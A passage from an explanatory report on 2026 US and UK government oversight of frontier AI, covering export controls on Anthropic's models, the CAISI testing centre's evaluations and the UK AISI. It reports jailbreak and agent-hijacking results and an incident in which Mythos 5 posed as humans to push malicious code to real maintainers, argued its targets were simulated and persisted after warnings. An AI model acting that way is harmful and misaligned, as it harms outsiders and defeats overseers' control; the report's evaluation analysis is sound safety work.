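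Outsiders could confirm that Fable was refusing more requests, because programmers would run into the refusals, but they could not check the 99% figure without the technique, which Anthropic had a good reason not to publish. They also could not find out which earlier fixes CAISI and the NSA had rejected, or why. Even members of Congress had to ask for the government's evidence. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick requesting the technical evaluations, the criteria and the standard of evidence behind the order (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

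### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on the day Mythos 5 returned, but only to a short list of government-approved partners. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI restricted the release at the administration's request. According to Axios, a wider release was still on hold on 3 July, and OpenAI was discussing it with officials every day. Transformer reports that the administration later approved the wider release, and again found that CAISI had only a peripheral role.

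Outsiders learned even less from this case than from Anthropic's. There was no public order or reported jailbreak, and neither side explained which tests the model had to pass. The delay fits the rule that the unnamed official gave Axios in June, that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. The official did not say how anyone would measure that level.

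### Precaution, improvisation or retaliation

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, argues in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that if people could easily jailbreak Fable, the risk might be large enough to justify intervention, as it would be with other technologies. A suspension can also be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Amazon's warning deserved attention because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic got into trouble. By Goldman's test of interests and biases, that makes Amazon a more credible source than a rival would have been.

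The order was a strange precaution, though. In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Elizabeth Nolan Brown asks why a model too dangerous for any foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, would be safe in the hands of Americans. Part of the answer is that officials didn't intend Americans to keep it; they used the ban on foreigners to get a recall under a law that regulates exports. According to Axios, when Amodei called Lutnick to say that the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

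That explanation makes the order more logical but legally weaker. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's authority plausible on its face but thinks it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an "export". In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the House thought existing law didn't cover it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An essay for the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items they might help someone make.

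A second concern would better explain the focus on foreigners. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic had earlier cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. If this was an important motive, much of the public argument about jailbreaks was irrelevant, and Anthropic was responding to only part of the case against it. The government could have cleared this up by giving its reasons.

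The ban also hindered safety work. Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did, which was the main complaint in the open letter. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that restricting foreign access shuts out other countries' AI safety institutes and weakens the evidence about risks. The order's wording covered the British testers who had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. If the government was worried about weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, these testers were some of the most useful people to keep working on them.

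In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Justin Hendrix blames the suspension on improvisation. On returning to office, Trump had cancelled an order under which the Commerce Department would have collected developers' safety test results. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new one that asked companies to share frontier models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Anthropic released Fable a week later. Officials said that Anthropic had failed to honour the order, and several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company knew its release would be the first test of the order. But the order was voluntary and expressly rejected mandatory licensing, so a company could hardly have learned from it what would get its model banned.

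Brown thinks the suspension looks like payback. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A California court found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The day after the suspension, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the government's silence about its reasons encouraged such suspicions, and that the Commerce Department could end them by publishing guidance on the threat.

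A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated, and some evidence supports this. Hegseth did not make the decision. Bessent, who passed on Amazon's warning, had been trying to repair relations with Anthropic, and according to Transformer, he and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. The controls ended after 18 days, in exchange for a fix and promises of cooperation. The administration also held back GPT-5.6, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was on good enough terms with Trump to sit beside him at the G7. That delay is weaker evidence, though, because it came after the accusations of favouritism and OpenAI got a request rather than a 90-minute deadline.

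The most likely explanation is that officials had a real worry, no agreed way to judge it, and little patience with Anthropic. They repeatedly told reporters that the company's attitude had led to the controls. One source said that the suspension "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Officials can fairly consider whether a developer is willing to fix a flaw, because an unfixed flaw stays dangerous. But another source told Axios that a change of attitude might be needed so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", which is not a standard a developer can test a model against. Uren advised Anthropic to say yes the next time officials asked it to reassess its guardrails. That is probably shrewd, but a company can do it without making its model any safer.

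Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. Brown doubts that any law could keep politics out once officials have this power. A published limit on something measurable would at least make favouritism easier to spot, because outsiders could ask why one company's model was suspended while another's with the same score stayed available. Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

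## The US federal centre for testing AI

When Commerce Department officials suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, the department already had a centre whose staff could judge the company's safeguards. They test frontier models, compare American models with Chinese ones and write testing guidance. But the centre has few staff and a small budget, and no developer or official has to follow its advice.

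### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an AI safety summit in Britain. Elizabeth Kelly was appointed its first director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more work on national security and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that President Trump had ordered the executive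 branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

The centre's name has changed more than its work. It signs voluntary agreements with developers that let its staff test models before release. It evaluates American and foreign models, mainly to see whether they could help someone with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It also drafts voluntary guidance. NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* to request comments on one draft, about testing language models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Another draft, open for comment until February 2027, covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

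According to the mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre is to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty is in tension with its others, because its staff are supposed to look for faults in American models while also defending the models' makers against foreign regulators.

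### How the centre tested a DeepSeek model

In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models that were about two months old, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind the frontier.

The staff ran V4 on rented servers, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check their setup, they first reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Then they tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. They had chosen the overall set of benchmarks in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly. In one of them, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The centre built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train their models on its answers.

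| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

V4 nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the public science and software tests but falls well behind on PortBench and the hacking puzzles. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on material resembling the public tests, or V4 may be worse at long practical tasks. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

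To combine the benchmarks, the staff borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. Unlike a plain average, this method allows for how hard each task was, so the staff can compare models that did not all take the same tasks. The centre then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

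The eight-month estimate comes from matching V4's score with that of GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier. It is a useful summary but not very solid, because it depends on giving the five fields equal weight. In mathematics alone, there is almost no lag. V4's margin of error, 28 points either way, does not account for the choice of weights. However, the centre published enough detail for readers to dispute the weights, which most system cards don't allow.

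The staff also compared costs on seven benchmarks. On five of them, V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability.

The announcement of the centre's first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, had been more political. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* opened with a statement from Lutnick that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Staff had tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely than the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

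Small choices of method can't explain a gap as large as the one between 94% and 8%, and a cabinet secretary's enthusiasm for the results doesn't make them wrong. But TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* pointed out that the staff tested downloaded copies rather than DeepSeek's own online service, which might have extra filters.

The staff can also work fast. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. On 23 July the centre and the UK AI Security Institute published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Defenders therefore had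 a preliminary warning before attackers could run K3 on their own computers.

### What $10 million buys

Published figures for the centre's 2026 budget differ because some include a loan. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. The Institute for Progress puts the budget at $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan, which the centre received from a federal technology fund and is spreading over two years. The $15 million figure is a better guide to what the centre can spend this year, though the loan is a less dependable source of money than Congress.

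In March 2026 the centre had 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the pro-administration America First Policy Institute. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing, one of the main expenses of testing AI. Britain's counterpart has several times the money and staff.

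The centre partly makes up for this by using other organisations' capacity. The data and testing company Scale AI built it a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions on topics with both beneficial and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale tested about 30 models, and that most of them usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be misused. The finding is worthwhile, but this first benchmark came 20 months after the partnership began in February 2025. Scale also builds testing systems for private companies, so the centre's independence depends partly on a contractor with customers in the industry.

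### Why the government struggles to hire AI experts

Pay is the obvious problem. Mahmood reports that the main federal pay scale stops at $195,200 and the top executive scale at $250,600, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. Bonuses don't help much, because total pay still can't exceed the executive limit. The government can make exceptions for critical positions, but each needs approval.

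Ordinary federal hiring is also slow. Managers have to rank candidates under rules originally meant to prevent favouritism. Agencies can skip most of these rules for AI jobs until 2028, and Mahmood thinks finding suitable candidates is now harder than choosing among them.

Conflict-of-interest rules make recruitment even harder. Someone who leaves a developer for the government generally has to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to list on the stock market, so an employee might give up far more by selling shares than by taking a lower salary. The rules are sensible, since nobody should test a model while owning part of the company that made it, but they impose the largest financial loss on the people who know frontier models best.

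Some proposed remedies would weaken the centre's independence. Mahmood suggests a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. This could work well for installing software at the Pentagon, where Mahmood would try it first, but an evaluator who works for a developer the rest of the year would find it much harder to criticise that developer. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, favours "tours of duty", in which experts come to the centre for a limited time, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is better, though people on short tours will soon need another job, often in the industry they evaluated.

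Despite all this, the centre has attracted good people. Transformer reported in July that it was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, according to Transformer, was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI and later joined the board of the company's foundation. Government service evidently appeals to some experts who could earn more elsewhere, but their careers also include work for the companies they test.

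### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided on someone else. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

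If the Post is right, officials treated having worked at an AI developer, or at least at Anthropic, as disqualifying. A former Anthropic researcher going easy on Anthropic is a reasonable worry, but the usual remedy is to make the person sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their old employer. Removing them altogether also gives other researchers reason to fear that if they leave a well-paid job for the government, they could be dismissed within a week.

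Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the centre in late April and resigned in July (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*). The Commerce Department gave no public reason. It expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running it alongside the rest of the agency.

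### The June order and the halt to publication

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to share frontier models before release, and told agencies to use AI for cyber defence and prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled attacks, according to a law firm's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The order mattered to the centre mainly because it assigned other agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities. Those agencies are the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend essential services. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think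 tank, saw the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with the serious risks AI poses to national security.

About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

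The centre continued to publish some work after June, although *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, says that it has stopped publishing its research. The list of its publications on NIST's website includes guidance and assessments of Chinese models from those months, among them one of GLM-5.3, which was released in August. All the model assessments listed since the centre was renamed in 2025 are of Chinese models. The last listed assessment of an American model was a joint test with Britain, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute.

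So Americans can read the centre's detailed criticism of Chinese models, but they learn about American models mainly when those are included for comparison. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, compared GLM-5.2 with American models on a test of how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. The centre's staff tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which only the models' developers could allow.

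### Whether secret testing is enough

There is a good case for involving the NSA, because its specialists know how foreign hackers work and which systems they attack. They can also build tests from classified information that the centre's staff may never see, whereas the centre's own mission covers only unclassified evaluations. Secrecy also keeps the details of the tests from attackers.

However, the order solves the problem of expertise by further restricting everyone else's access to test results. The public can't see them, and developers and researchers can see them only if the NSA agrees. The NSA doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but it has its own interests. It spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and a flaw that a model finds can be more useful for spying while it stays secret. The new process also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not help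 anyone judge whether a model could assist with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

Secret tests could still inform the public if developers could not release a model that failed, because people would then know that any released model had passed. Under the June order, taking part is voluntary and failing has no set consequence, so people can't tell from a model's release whether it passed. The government can use other laws, as it did with export controls that month, but then people learn only that officials were worried.

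Publishing the scores and keeping the tasks secret would be a better compromise. The centre already does this with PortBench, and readers could see from its score for Mythos Preview that the model was unusually dangerous without learning how to attack Chrome. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked for something similar in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June. He supported the NSA's role and wanted the centre to work with the agency, but also to publish its own research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Some results would still have to stay secret. For instance, a score that revealed an unknown weakness in the power grid should go to the grid's operators first.

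### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this report to The Information, a technology news site. A White House official said the move was due to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

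Critics fear that politics will influence judgements on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being near the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June suggest they have a point about influence. The centre had tested Anthropic's model, but people the president listened to decided what to do about it. The centre's experts might have been harder to overlook if they had worked near the president instead of in another department.

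The record so far gives more support to the critics. According to the same Reuters story, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the White House was already closely involved. During roughly that period, the centre lost two directors and Cairncross helped to stop its public reports. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could use more resources, but Congress controls spending regardless of whom the centre reports to.

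The centre also had limited independence to begin with. No law protects its director or its right to publish, and the White House removed Burns while the centre still answered to the Commerce Department. Its staff have been fairly independent of developers, who don't pay them, but never of the administration. People who want to know whether an American model is safe need its testers to be independent of both, especially when the administration wants American AI to win.

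### Proposals in Congress

The bill that has advanced furthest is the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would establish the centre in law, so a future administration couldn't simply close it, and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

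| Proposal | Money per year | Other changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million, 2027–2032 | Puts the centre into law and orders a study of moving it out of NIST | Through committee in June 2026; no vote by the full House as of July |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Moves the centre out of NIST but keeps it in Commerce; has it license private auditors | Discussion draft, not introduced as of July |
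| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster tests of frontier models and more work on Chinese ones | Request to Congress |
| EPIC Act | No fixed sum | Creates a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work | Introduced in the current Congress |

Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer reports that a House rule also kept the bill from going above $20 million. The bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would have to provide it in a separate spending law. Even the full $20 million would be less than the $27 million the White House had requested before Mythos Preview came out.

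The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan, and about $26 million for a minimal version. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67–155 million, plus up to $275 million to set up a larger centre with computers secure enough to hold a developer's most valuable models. These are rough estimates by people who want a bigger centre, but they are based on the staff and computing needed for specific tasks, and both imply that $10 million is far too little.

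The EPIC Act could raise money for the centre faster, but if AI companies paid for its work through a foundation, the centre would start to depend on the companies it tests. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That may be public-spirited, but the centre can't delay a release, which also makes it a convenient overseer for developers.

Some lawmakers want to move the centre out of the Commerce Department because that department's main purpose, economic growth, can conflict with safety. They have considered the State Department, the Pentagon and the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets. Energy seems the most suitable of the three for technical work. The Pentagon would be an odd choice to run a neutral testing centre after its dispute with Anthropic, and it might well publish less.

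Moving the centre or increasing its budget would not make developers hand over their models or act on what its staff find. The Federation of American Scientists wants the White House to study whether the centre needs legal powers to demand access to models and to compel evidence after an incident, as crash investigators can. Obernolte's bill would mostly let the centre continue its current work with more security and a little more money. Secure funding would help with recruitment, but a legal duty to publish test results for American models, with narrow exceptions for secrets, would probably do more for public trust than another $10 million.

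## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier AI, has far more money than its American counterpart and better connections in its own government, but no more power over developers. It is the best-known attempt to give a government its own AI experts without giving them the right to demand a model or stop a release. Its competence came into question in July 2026, when models it was testing attacked real people.

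### Money, staff and pay

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then the institute had about £66 million a year. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times that of the American centre and its staff at more than three times. If the American centre's loan is left out, the institute's funding is more than eight times as large.

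AISI doesn't outbid the industry for staff. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered most researchers between £65,000 and £145,000, including a technical allowance on top of the civil service salary. The top figure is close to the limit of the main American federal pay scale, so pay alone can't explain why AISI recruits better. It helps that British salaries are generally lower, and AISI is probably a more attractive employer because it is larger and has its own research programme.

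Many of AISI's senior people came from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. According to Transformer, AISI seems to have more influence across government than the American centre, partly through its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

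AISI's closeness to ministers makes it less independent. Its staff don't depend on developers for their salaries, but they work for a government that signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to encourage the companies to work with public services and invest in Britain.

### How a test before release works

Developers voluntarily give AISI access to models before launch. For tests of dangerous abilities, they let AISI switch off some of the filters that ordinary users face, so that testers can find out the most a model can do. AISI often also sees a model's full written reasoning, which developers usually summarise or hide.

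In a cyber test, the model acts as an agent in a cyber range, a simulated network where it must find a protected piece of data. The testers run the same challenge many times because a model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Scores on short tasks can miss important differences between models. In April 2026, for example, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was not much better than other recent models at individual cyber tasks, but could link them into long attacks.

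The institute's red team tests safeguards by leaving the filters on and trying to get past them. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In separate tests of model behaviour, AISI had four frontier models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, work as coding assistants inside a mock AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It confirmed no sabotage, although two of the Claude models often refused to help with the research. AISI warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when confident of success.

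No law sets how long AISI gets to test a model, and its testers had only brief access to Fable 5 before the June launch. The developer hears the results first, can fix what the testers find, and then decides whether to release the model. The public learns what the developer puts in its system card and what AISI publishes itself.

This arrangement produces findings. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre, though the American centre may have reported some privately. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Such counts show that the testers are useful to developers, but they are weaker evidence about whether the released models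 were safe, since readers rarely learn how serious each flaw was or how well the developer fixed it.

### The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

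In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It found that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to plant malicious code in a project there so that the machine would download it. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. The model opened an account under a false identity, submitted the code as an improvement and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human.

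An outside developer ran other code from Mythos 5 in a sealed environment and warned the maintainers that the code was malicious. The model then used a second fake identity to vouch for its own work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). A human maintainer refused to approve the code. The model was still pressing for approval when it used up the computing allowance for the run.

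One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. They also told GitHub and helped remove what the agents had left. AISI published its first report on 4 August, then scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

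### Two investigations of one model

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. They shared findings while they worked but ran separate experiments.

AISI's researchers restarted the worst run, with a simulated internet, from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. A model can't hold a long task in memory, so it works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 attempts. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. They then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues,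 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

The model often justified itself badly. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers have such a file. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

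When Anthropic restarted the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. When Anthropic restarted it in the middle of the attack or later, similar edits hardly mattered, and the model stopped in only 5% of replays. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" explains this. That would also explain why AISI's result seemed to differ, because AISI restarted the model when it had already planned the attack. If Anthropic is right, a warning helps much more before an agent commits to a plan than after.

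| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Blames on the model | Biased reasoning about whether targets were real, and attacks that the model itself called harmful when asked | "A severe form of dishonesty" towards real people, and a failure to stop once it had begun |
| Blames on the test | Open internet access, no live monitoring, no ban on acting against outsiders, and faulty instructions in some runs | Faulty instructions that made success by permitted means "very difficult, if not impossible" |
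| Why newer models attack less | Better training or greater awareness of being tested; the evidence can't separate them | Better training may have contributed |

The faulty instructions told the model that the intended route through the network was off limits. This made the task much harder, but it doesn't excuse what happened. AISI says some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that in 7 of 10 runs with the faulty instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the route it had been told to leave alone.

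Anthropic and AISI each had an interest in blaming the other. Anthropic could have pointed to the open internet and the disabled filters, and AISI could have pointed to the model. Both instead accepted a good share of the blame, which makes their agreement about the basic facts more believable. They disagree about the newer models, which Anthropic has an interest in selling. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) was about a model that Anthropic's customers could by then replace with a better-behaved successor.

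To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios, each a hacking challenge with an innocent outsider within reach, and ran eight models through them several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

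The low scores are also difficult to interpret. Mythos 5 wondered in only 2% of runs whether it was in an alignment test, while the newer Claude models suspected it much more often. Suppose a model runs through the scenarios 300 times without attacking, but suspects a test in 280 of them. Only the other 20 runs show how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and a model that attacked in 14% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20 without attacking (0.86²⁰). AISI was right not to credit the improvement to training alone, though a developer could easily report the same zero as a success in its system card.

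### What the incident says about a government tester

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". This failure had little to do with its technical knowledge of the models. The timing made it worse, because AISI's agents began misbehaving four days after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in. They did so in a cyber test that deliberately allowed internet access and included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. An alert institute would have paused such tests on 21 July, or at least watched them live.

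The programmer Simon Willison introduced the news on his blog with the words "It happened again" (Willison, 2026). The developers had indeed made similar mistakes. In tests that Anthropic described in September, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. AISI caught its agents within about three days of the first unsanctioned action, whereas OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks. Anthropic was also slower than AISI in at least one case. Bot Mutiny reports that Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting a false homicide tip that a Claude model had sent them.

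The incident shows that measuring a dangerous model and containing one are different skills, and that AISI had more of the first. Its main alarm was general network monitoring, which happened to pick up the use of Tor. An agent that attacked the same project over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. The incident doesn't show that a government is less competent at this work than a company.

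AISI has since promised to run such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. That is sensible, though it makes the tests less realistic, because a human attacker would have internet access. AISI is also sharing transcripts with METR for an independent review. The review should be useful because AISI's own researchers relied heavily on Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the models being tested, to simulate the environments and classify the results.

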